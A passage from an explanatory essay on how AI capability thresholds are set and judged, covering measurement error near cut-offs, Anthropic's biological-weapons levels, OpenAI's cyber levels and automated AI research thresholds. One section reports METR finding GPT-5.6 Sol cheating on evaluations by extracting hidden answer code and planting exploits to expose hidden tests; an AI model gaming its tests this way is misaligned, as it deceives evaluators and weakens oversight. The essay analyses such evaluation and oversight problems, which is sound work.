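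Ragin insists that researchers justify the anchors with knowledge from outside the data. A principal components analysis does the opposite when it measures every model from the average of the current batch. Under Ragin's method, the rule-maker must therefore justify three anchors, whereas a simple cut-off needs only one justification. But the method shows which cases are doubtful, and it suits a duty that can vary by degree. The rule-maker must still choose how to combine scores. In fuzzy logic, membership in "A and B" is the lower of the two memberships. A model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 would thus have a combined membership of only 0.002, much as if it had to pass in all four domains.

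The third way starts from the cost of mistakes. Let C1 be the cost of acting needlessly and C2 the cost of wrongly failing to act, and let p be the probability that action is needed. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is therefore the cheaper option when

```
p > C1 / (C1 + C2)
```

If needless action and a wrongful failure to act are equally bad, the regulator should act when p is above 50 per cent. If the wrongful failure is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule of this kind in 1975 to help doctors decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

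To use the formula, people have to state what they are trading off, which neither of the other methods requires. But the harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate and falls on different people. A needless duty costs the developer money, while a missed danger may hurt the public. The probability in the formula must also concern a matter of fact, such as whether a patient has appendicitis, and there may be no fact about whether a borderline model is general-purpose. A regulator can avoid this problem by asking about a definite harm or, as below, about the model's true score.

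### Models close to the line

A test score is an estimate. If an evaluator asked slightly different questions, or repeated the same ones, the result would change a little. The standard error is the usual size of that change. Burden and colleagues publish no standard errors, so suppose that the combined score has a standard error of 0.15 and that errors follow the normal bell curve. The cut-off is 4.0.

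| True score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3.7 | 2% |
| 3.8 | 9% |
| 3.9 | 25% |
| 4.0 | 50% |
| 4.1 | 75% |
| 4.2 | 91% |

A model whose true score is 3.9, just below the cut-off, would pass about a quarter of the time. The 0.23 gap between GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter model could also be partly due to chance.

Some domains are harder to measure than others. According to a chart from the ADeLe Team, verbal expression scores come from fewer than 300 items, compared with more than 3,000 for logical reasoning.

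How the scores are combined affects how much these errors matter. Suppose a model has a true score of 4.2 in all four domains, and each domain has an independent standard error of 0.3. The mean then has a standard error of only 0.15, because some of the errors cancel out, and the model passes 91 per cent of the time. Under the three-of-four rule it passes 73 per cent of the time. If it has to pass in all four domains, it passes only 31 per cent of the time, because an error in any one domain can fail it. A strict rule that looks safer can therefore exempt most of the models it was meant to cover.

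In Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. Four more correct answers on the 198-question GPQA-diamond test would have put it over the cut-off. On a test of that length, chance variation in which questions are included gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how random errors affect the ranking by adding errors of about 5 percentage points to every score. Only 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models changed places, and the researchers conclude that the method is robust enough in practice. That may be true of the ranking as a whole, but a regulator cares mostly about the few models next to the cut-off, and the overall figure gives little information about them.

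One solution is a buffer zone. The regulator could fail models that score below 3.75, pass those that score above 4.25, and order a retest for any in between. Of the 15 models, only GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter model would need a retest. A model that scores just inside either edge of the zone would only have to be tested again.

If the regulator can't retest, the error-cost formula shows which way to move the cut-off. Suppose that every true score was equally likely before the test, and that missing a general-purpose model is 99 times as bad as wrongly counting a model as general-purpose. The regulator should then act when there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the true score is above 4.0, which is the case for any measured score above about 3.65. Seven of the 15 models would count as general-purpose instead of four. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off stays at 4.0.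 A regulator who has already lowered the cut-off because missing a model is the worse mistake shouldn't lower it again.

Retesting reduces random error if the evaluator averages all the results. Averaging four independent tests halves the standard error, so a model with a true score of 3.9 scores above the line 9 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. But if developers can choose which result to report, those who want to avoid the duties benefit from every extra attempt. A model with a true score of 4.1 has a 25 per cent chance of falling below the line on one test and a 69 per cent chance of doing so at least once in four. The rule must therefore require developers to declare every test they run.

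Repeating a faulty test doesn't reveal the fault, however. DeepSeek-R1 would have run out of space for its answers every time. An evaluator can catch such mistakes only by changing the set-up, for example by raising the limit on output length or asking another team to run the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator's result should count if it is substantially better than the developer's and was obtained with the methods the developer claims to have used.

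## Judging a threshold when tests are inconclusive: biological and chemical weapons

Nobody can directly test whether an AI model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because someone would have to make the weapon. AI companies have nevertheless tied some of their strictest safeguards to this ability. They judge it from written tests, expert opinion and harmless laboratory exercises, and for recent models this evidence has been inconclusive.

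### If-then commitments and risk thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes its principle as an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a stated level of capability, the company introduces a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block dangerous content and measures against theft of the model's files.

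This kind of commitment specifies a consequence but not always a fixed measure or cut-off. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or turn out to be too strict. It instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the threshold. This made the policy easier to update, but the people applying a threshold now had to decide each time what would count as crossing it.

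A capability threshold also leaves open how much danger is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast it with a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

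Risk thresholds are more principled, since harm is what people want to avoid, but estimates of AI risk are unreliable and companies have an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

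Suppose, with invented figures, that a government will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that a novice carries out a catastrophic attack. On average, one novice makes a serious attempt every hundred years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. If a model multiplies that chance by k, then:

```
added risk per year = 1/100 × 1/1,000 × (k − 1)
```

The added risk reaches the limit when k is 11, so a model would reach the capability threshold if it made success eleven times as likely. If novices make an attempt every ten years instead, a model that doubles the chance of success would reach it. Nobody knows the true rate of attempts, which is a good reason to let risk estimates inform a capability threshold but not determine it, as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

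### The wording of the levels

Anthropic's policy has two levels, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports, for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use them.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. The policy describes a well-resourced team using the model to do, from start to finish, work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Footnotes add that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the harm would be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

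OpenAI calls its corresponding level "High". In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reached this level if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. The framework counted anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice.

All three levels contain vague terms.

| Term | Level | What it leaves open |
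|---|---|---|
| "Significantly", "meaningful" | CB-1, High | How much likelier success has to become |
| "Basic" background | CB-1, High | Whether, say, a year of laboratory work is still basic |
| "Serious potential", "catastrophic" | CB-1 | How likely the harm has to be, and how large |
| "Functionally substitute" | CB-2 | Whether the model must match a specialist at every step or only at most of them |
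| "Novel" | CB-2 | How far a weapon has to differ from known ones, and in which respects |
| "Small number" of specialists | CB-2 | Little, since a footnote suggests hundreds |

Anthropic's footnotes remove some of this vagueness. One defines the baseline for CB-2 as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's 2021 baseline has the same purpose. Without a fixed date, each new model might look harmless compared with the previous one, even if the whole series had turned novices into experts. No footnote clarifies "significantly", and the phrase "meaningfully assist", which Anthropic used when it announced its revised policy in October 2024, is no more precise.

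### From "cannot rule out" to a "zone of ambiguity"

The lower threshold first affected a release in May 2025. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers evidence including trials of how much the models helped people, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous answers, and tests of biological knowledge. After these tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that called for ASL-3. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without claiming that the model had definitely crossed the threshold.

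The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the developer. A model counts as dangerous until its developer can show otherwise, and the developer also judges whether it has succeeded. The standard makes sense when missing a danger is far worse than adding a needless safeguard, but safeguards can hinder research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5.2, a widely available model, block most biology research tasks and pass them to another model. Organisations that need the stronger model for such work must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, a version with looser filters.

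By February 2026 Anthropic had found its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risks were low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risks were high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic had already added the safeguards, so the ambiguity mattered less for its own decisions than for its influence on others. The company had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act as well. A company can reasonably restrict its own product because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, but that uncertainty gives a competitor little reason to accept the same restrictions.

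### A trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial should be more informative than a written test, because it measures what people can do with a model's help. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the whole workflow. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed it, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

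The group with AI did no better on the main outcome, but this is weak evidence that the danger is exaggerated, because only 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without it. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. A rough calculation from these counts gives a ratio of success rates, with AI to without, of about 0.8, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 2.8. The result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or nearly three times as likely. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

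The figure of 1.4 is weak evidence that the danger is real. It comes from a post hoc analysis, meaning one the researchers had not planned before the trial, and its interval includes both no effect and a lower chance of success with AI. What a gain on one task means for a longer project is also unclear. If a project required three such tasks in a row, and AI multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. Using the ends of the interval instead gives 0.4 and 18.

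The age of the models also matters. Anthropic complains that by the time a laboratory study ends, more powerful models are available. If a trial clearly showed that mid-2025 models helped novices, the result would probably still apply to their successors, but a clear finding that they didn't help would be little evidence about a model released a year later. A trial with novices is also relevant to CB-1 but hardly at all to CB-2, which is about well-funded teams.

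About 95 per cent of the group with AI failed to complete the workflow, which is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models had turned novices into competent laboratory workers. The trial also suggests that high scores on written tests do not reliably predict how much a model helps in practice, but neither finding establishes whether the help was "significant".

### What more testing can settle

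The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "significantly help" means. To separate the two, suppose Anthropic defined the phrase as multiplying success on a typical laboratory task by some number. The table uses the trial's estimate and interval, and assumes the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An effect counts as "ruled out" if its probability is below 5 per cent.

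| "Significantly" means at least | Probability that the effect is that large | Crossed, if it has to be more likely than not? | Crossed, unless ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 times | 13% | No | Yes |
| 3 times | 1% | No | No |

The evidence is the same in all three rows, but the verdict changes with the meaning of the word and, in the middle row, with the burden of proof.

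Suppose someone repeated the trial with 612 novices, four times as many, and again got an estimate of 1.4. The interval would shrink to roughly 1.0 to 1.9. The probability of at least a doubling would fall to about 1 per cent, so anyone who had defined "significantly" as a doubling would conclude that the models had not crossed the threshold, whichever burden of proof they used. For someone who had defined it as 1.2 times, the probability that the models had crossed it would rise to 82 per cent. The two would reach different verdicts from the same evidence, and a still larger trial wouldn't resolve their disagreement, so someone would have to stipulate a figure for "significantly".

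Stipulating a definition can't replace testing. If Anthropic announced tomorrow that "significantly" meant a doubling, the original trial would still leave a 13 per cent chance that the models had reached it. Evaluators who disagree can ask whether they would still disagree if they knew the exact size of the effect. If they would, they need to work on the definition; otherwise, they need more evidence.

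Anthropic says its zone of ambiguity exists because the science of evaluation is not developed enough to give definite answers. Another cause is that the policy gives no figure for "significantly", so even a perfect trial could leave open whether a model had passed the threshold.

### Five verdicts on CB-2

The higher threshold changed during 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applied it to models that could "significantly help" attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to cause harm "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 introduced the current wording on 26 May. The threshold is now harder to reach in that a model must replace scarce expertise, not just help significantly, but easier to reach in that harm on the scale of COVID-19 is enough. Anthropic said it wanted the wording to match more closely the threat it was concerned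 about. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification.

In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the earlier February wording, that admission would have been strong evidence that the model met the first half of the test, leaving the scale of the harm as the main question. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the old wording would have led to a different verdict, which is a drawback of revising a threshold while models are close to it.

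Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 had not reached CB-2 in July, and it reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, and Mythos 5.2 in November. It said that it held the judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

The burden of proof seems to have shifted. In May 2025, Anthropic acted as if a model had crossed the lower threshold because it was unsure whether the model had. In 2026, it had doubts about the higher threshold but concluded that its models had not crossed it. Anthropic sometimes declares a threshold met before any current model has clearly reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it did so for AI research in November because of what it expected from future models.

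The change made less practical difference than it might seem. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures related to both levels for Mythos 5, although it found that the model had reached only the first. The post proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model has reduced. Each new level would have its own borderline cases, but crossing one could have smaller consequences. An evaluator might also find it easier to judge whether a model removes a particular obstacle than whether it replaces a world-leading specialist.

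These verdicts are based largely on human judgment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of Anthropic's case rests on exercises in which people worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Such exercises can reveal weaknesses that an automated test would miss, but they are slow to repeat, and two panels could set the threshold at different points.

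In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes some results for the November model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have triggered it.

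His question is fair. If every model is slightly better than the last and nobody has named a figure, no release ever seems to cross the threshold, just as no single grain seems to make a heap. Anthropic could name a figure before each round of tests, then change it for the next round and explain why. Outsiders could then see whether the company had moved the threshold after seeing the results. Updating the figure each round would also address an objection Anthropic might raise, that a fixed figure would soon be out of date, as its earlier tests were.

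### Precaution and the weakened promise

There is a good case for activating safeguards before anyone has proved them necessary, because an attack could do irreversible harm, while a company can loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict. Waiting for proof would also mean waiting for trials of models that are already out of date. Anthropic says that it could introduce ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, and that the policy pushed it to develop better filters.

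But Anthropic also promised in the policy not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, and version 3.0 weakened that promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. For models far more capable than CB-1 requires, the current version commits the company to delays in two situations: when it has a significant lead over all its competitors, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe.

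In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

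Anthropic replies that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also says that a single company may be unable to provide the safeguards that more dangerous models would need. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, according to Mowshowitz.

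Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment, although no incident had prompted this. Supporters can cite the delay as evidence that the company still takes precautions. The delay doesn't address the critics' concern, which is what Anthropic is required to do when it would prefer not to.

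Both sides have a point, partly because they are discussing different consequences. When a threshold triggers filters, "cannot rule out" is a workable standard, since a false alarm costs some money and inconveniences some biologists. If the same standard triggered a halt, a company whose tests were inconclusive might have to stop at almost every release. That is a reason not to require a halt on such weak evidence, but a company could still bind itself to something smaller, such as publishing its criteria before each round of tests.

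Anthropic could also let a third party judge the results. It writes that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, since companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Yet under its own policy, the chief executive and another senior staff member make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate. The policy automatically requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. A model could therefore be very close to CB-2 without triggering that requirement.

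## Thresholds for cyberattack and for automated AI research

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability much more directly than its ability to help make biological weapons. They can give it a copy of a real web browser and see whether it can break in, without harming anyone. They can also observe AI doing research, because developers already use it to build their next models. These measurements are more informative than any available for biological weapons, but people still disagree about what counts as success, such as whether three successful attempts out of ten are enough or whether a model has completed a task if it cheated.

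### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking. OpenAI counts a model as "High" if it can develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. A zero-day exploit breaks into a system through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

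OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two alternative conditions for "Critical". The first is that the model can, without human intervention, find zero-days "of all severity levels" and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A model that only helps a person can therefore reach High but not Critical. Neither definition gives a number for "many" or a success rate for "can".

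On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet it, and *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence.

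Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

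This is strong evidence of skill, but it fits the definition less closely. The expert assessments that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system, and the definition's "many" critical systems might reasonably mean more than two. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold also replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which would allow occasional help. A strict reader could have called the case unclear on 1 September. OpenAI had good reason not to wait, since a model that can do this to two well-protected products can probably do it to others.

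OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the verdict because it concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company was planning a broadly available version. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

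### How often a model has to succeed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack with 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

A small improvement at each step makes a large difference over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 per cent of steps to finish 30 per cent of attacks, and at 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. A model that succeeded at 90 per cent of steps would finish only about 3 per cent of attacks. An evaluator who looked only at completed attacks might see almost no progress until shortly before the model became dangerous. It therefore helps to publish the number of steps completed as well.

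The right cut-off for completed attacks depends largely on how many attempts an attacker gets.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 5 attempts | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 30% | 83% | 7 |
| 60% | 99% | 3 |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 1 |

An attacker who can easily try again, or attack a hundred companies at once, can do great damage with a model that usually fails. A success rate of 30 per cent is much less dangerous if the first failure alerts the victim. A simulation may also be easier to attack than a real network monitored by security staff.

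A regulator could work backwards from this to a cut-off. If it assumes that an attacker gets five attempts and decides that an even chance of at least one success is unacceptable, the cut-off is about 13 per cent per attempt. Ten runs are a small sample, however. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, so its rate was probably, but not certainly, above 13 per cent. The range for the later checkpoint is 26 to 88 per cent, all above the cut-off. The results do not firmly establish that the later checkpoint was better, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time.

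### One model with three time horizons

The best-known measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR estimates this by giving the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, and the model may need far less time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

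In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

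| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluator excludes those tasks, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's horizon under the first scoring method and within it under the other two. Excluding the cheating also discards information. It left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

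The right way to score cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A company that needs working software should count cheating as failure. For someone worried about cyberattacks, counting it as plain failure would be odd, because a model that breaks into its own test environment has shown some of the ability in question. The middle method treats cheating as unrelated to difficulty, but a model may well cheat most on tasks that it can't do honestly.

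METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The test results are a reasonable basis, but the trend is a weaker one, because a threshold for self-improvement is meant to detect when progress departs from the trend.

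### Three definitions of automated research

Companies use at least three definitions of how far AI has taken over AI research, and each measures something different.

| | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research threshold | Whether AI could replace all its researchers, or has doubled the rate of AI progress | Not declared reached before November 2026 |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | The share of its research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
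| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Whether AI can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached in September 2026, according to OpenAI |

Only the first is an operational threshold, since the index has no cut-off. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work was at AL3 or above in August, but none of the work it measured was at AL5.

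OpenAI's intern also works under supervision, which makes it unclear what the intern "does" itself. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. If a supervisor steps in twice and the work gets finished, managers might disagree about whether the intern did it. The definition could settle this by stating how much help a person may give.

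Anthropic could report 26 per cent in September without having crossed its own threshold, because the threshold does not measure the share of work that models lead. One part requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines as within a factor of five. Leading a quarter of the work under supervision is far short of that. The other part is about the speed of progress, and the share of work that models lead is weak evidence of speed.

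Suppose, for simplicity, that the index measured shares of researchers' time and that researchers did their tasks one after another. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, the work would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the rest, research would go 2.7 times as fast, but the index could still be 26 per cent.

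The parts of a process that stay slow limit the overall speedup, a pattern known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company's AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input.

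A share of tasks, like a score for general intelligence, depends on how someone divides the list. Epoch AI split the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and asked for corrections in case it had misdescribed or missed any. If an index counted 100 tasks equally and AI led 26, splitting ten of the 26 in two would raise AI's share to 33 per cent without any change in the work itself.

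### From an entry-level researcher to twice the progress

Anthropic has reworded its research threshold several times.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | AI that can "significantly advance" AI development |
| March 2025 (2.1) | Two levels: AI that fully automates entry-level research, and AI that dramatically speeds up the scaling of models |
| February 2026 (3.0) | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
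| April 2026 (3.1) | The same doubling, with "progress" defined as AI's overall capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 (3.4) | A doubling of the actual rate, so AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere does not count |

The biggest change came in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. A model that could do everything a new recruit does might have crossed the old threshold while remaining well short of the new one. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that adding earlier or easier thresholds, with weaker safeguards, may be sensible.

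The April clarification matters more than it seems to. The policy gives the example of a year in which developers triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of such progress in one year would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. If AI doubled progress on methods alone while compute grew as before, the gain would be 3 × 9, or 27.

```
normal year:                  3 × 3  =  9
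methods progress twice as fast:   3 × 9  = 27
twice the overall progress:       9 × 9  = 81
```

A 27-fold gain is only one and a half normal years of progress, because 9^1.5 = 27. If compute stayed fixed, methods would have to improve 27-fold in one year, which normally takes three. Even doubling the rate of progress on methods may take far more than twice the labour. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* makes the related point that speeding up researchers' labour fivefold need not make research five times as fast.

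The July revision addresses a case that readers had raised, in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI has kept it steady. AI has then doubled progress relative to what it would have been. Anthropic does not count this, because it wants to catch the start of a runaway process, and a steady rate may simply continue. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revised wording helps because people can observe the actual rate of progress but can only estimate what it would have been without AI. They still need that estimate for the final condition, that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

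### Nearly twice as fast in October 2026

METR tried to measure this speed-up from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports the results, which METR published in early November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on an index of the company's own test results, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to account for other sources of uncertainty. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's part in research, though this estimate was very uncertain, and did not think growth in compute explained the acceleration.

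The estimated speed-up is 1.9, just below the threshold of two, and the range includes values on both sides. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling of the fastest sustained rate of progress seen without much help from AI. METR compared the new rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 20 per cent above METR's baseline, the speed-up falls to about 1.6. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, though further automation could make the figure too low.

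Anthropic's November declaration relied on what the company expected from future models. This fits the policy, which counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. An expected doubling is harder for outsiders to check, but if the company waited to observe one, it would be preparing safeguards after progress had already accelerated.

Staff impressions would have given a very different answer, since some Anthropic employees thought, in informal polls in October, that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Both figures could be right, because people answer for the tasks they use AI for, while METR measured the models that resulted from the work.

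### Who judges the results

OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical, and Anthropic judges whether its own models meet its research threshold. Both companies know more about their models than anyone else and have a financial interest in the result. Anthropic's judgment also determines whether its rules on automatic outside review and delays can apply.

Outside evaluators can correct a developer's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. But the review came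 late, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Mythos Preview.

The evaluators with the best access may be able to publish the least. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns that the public should not treat such work as formal oversight. In the later study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the information could help competitors. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgment more than usual.

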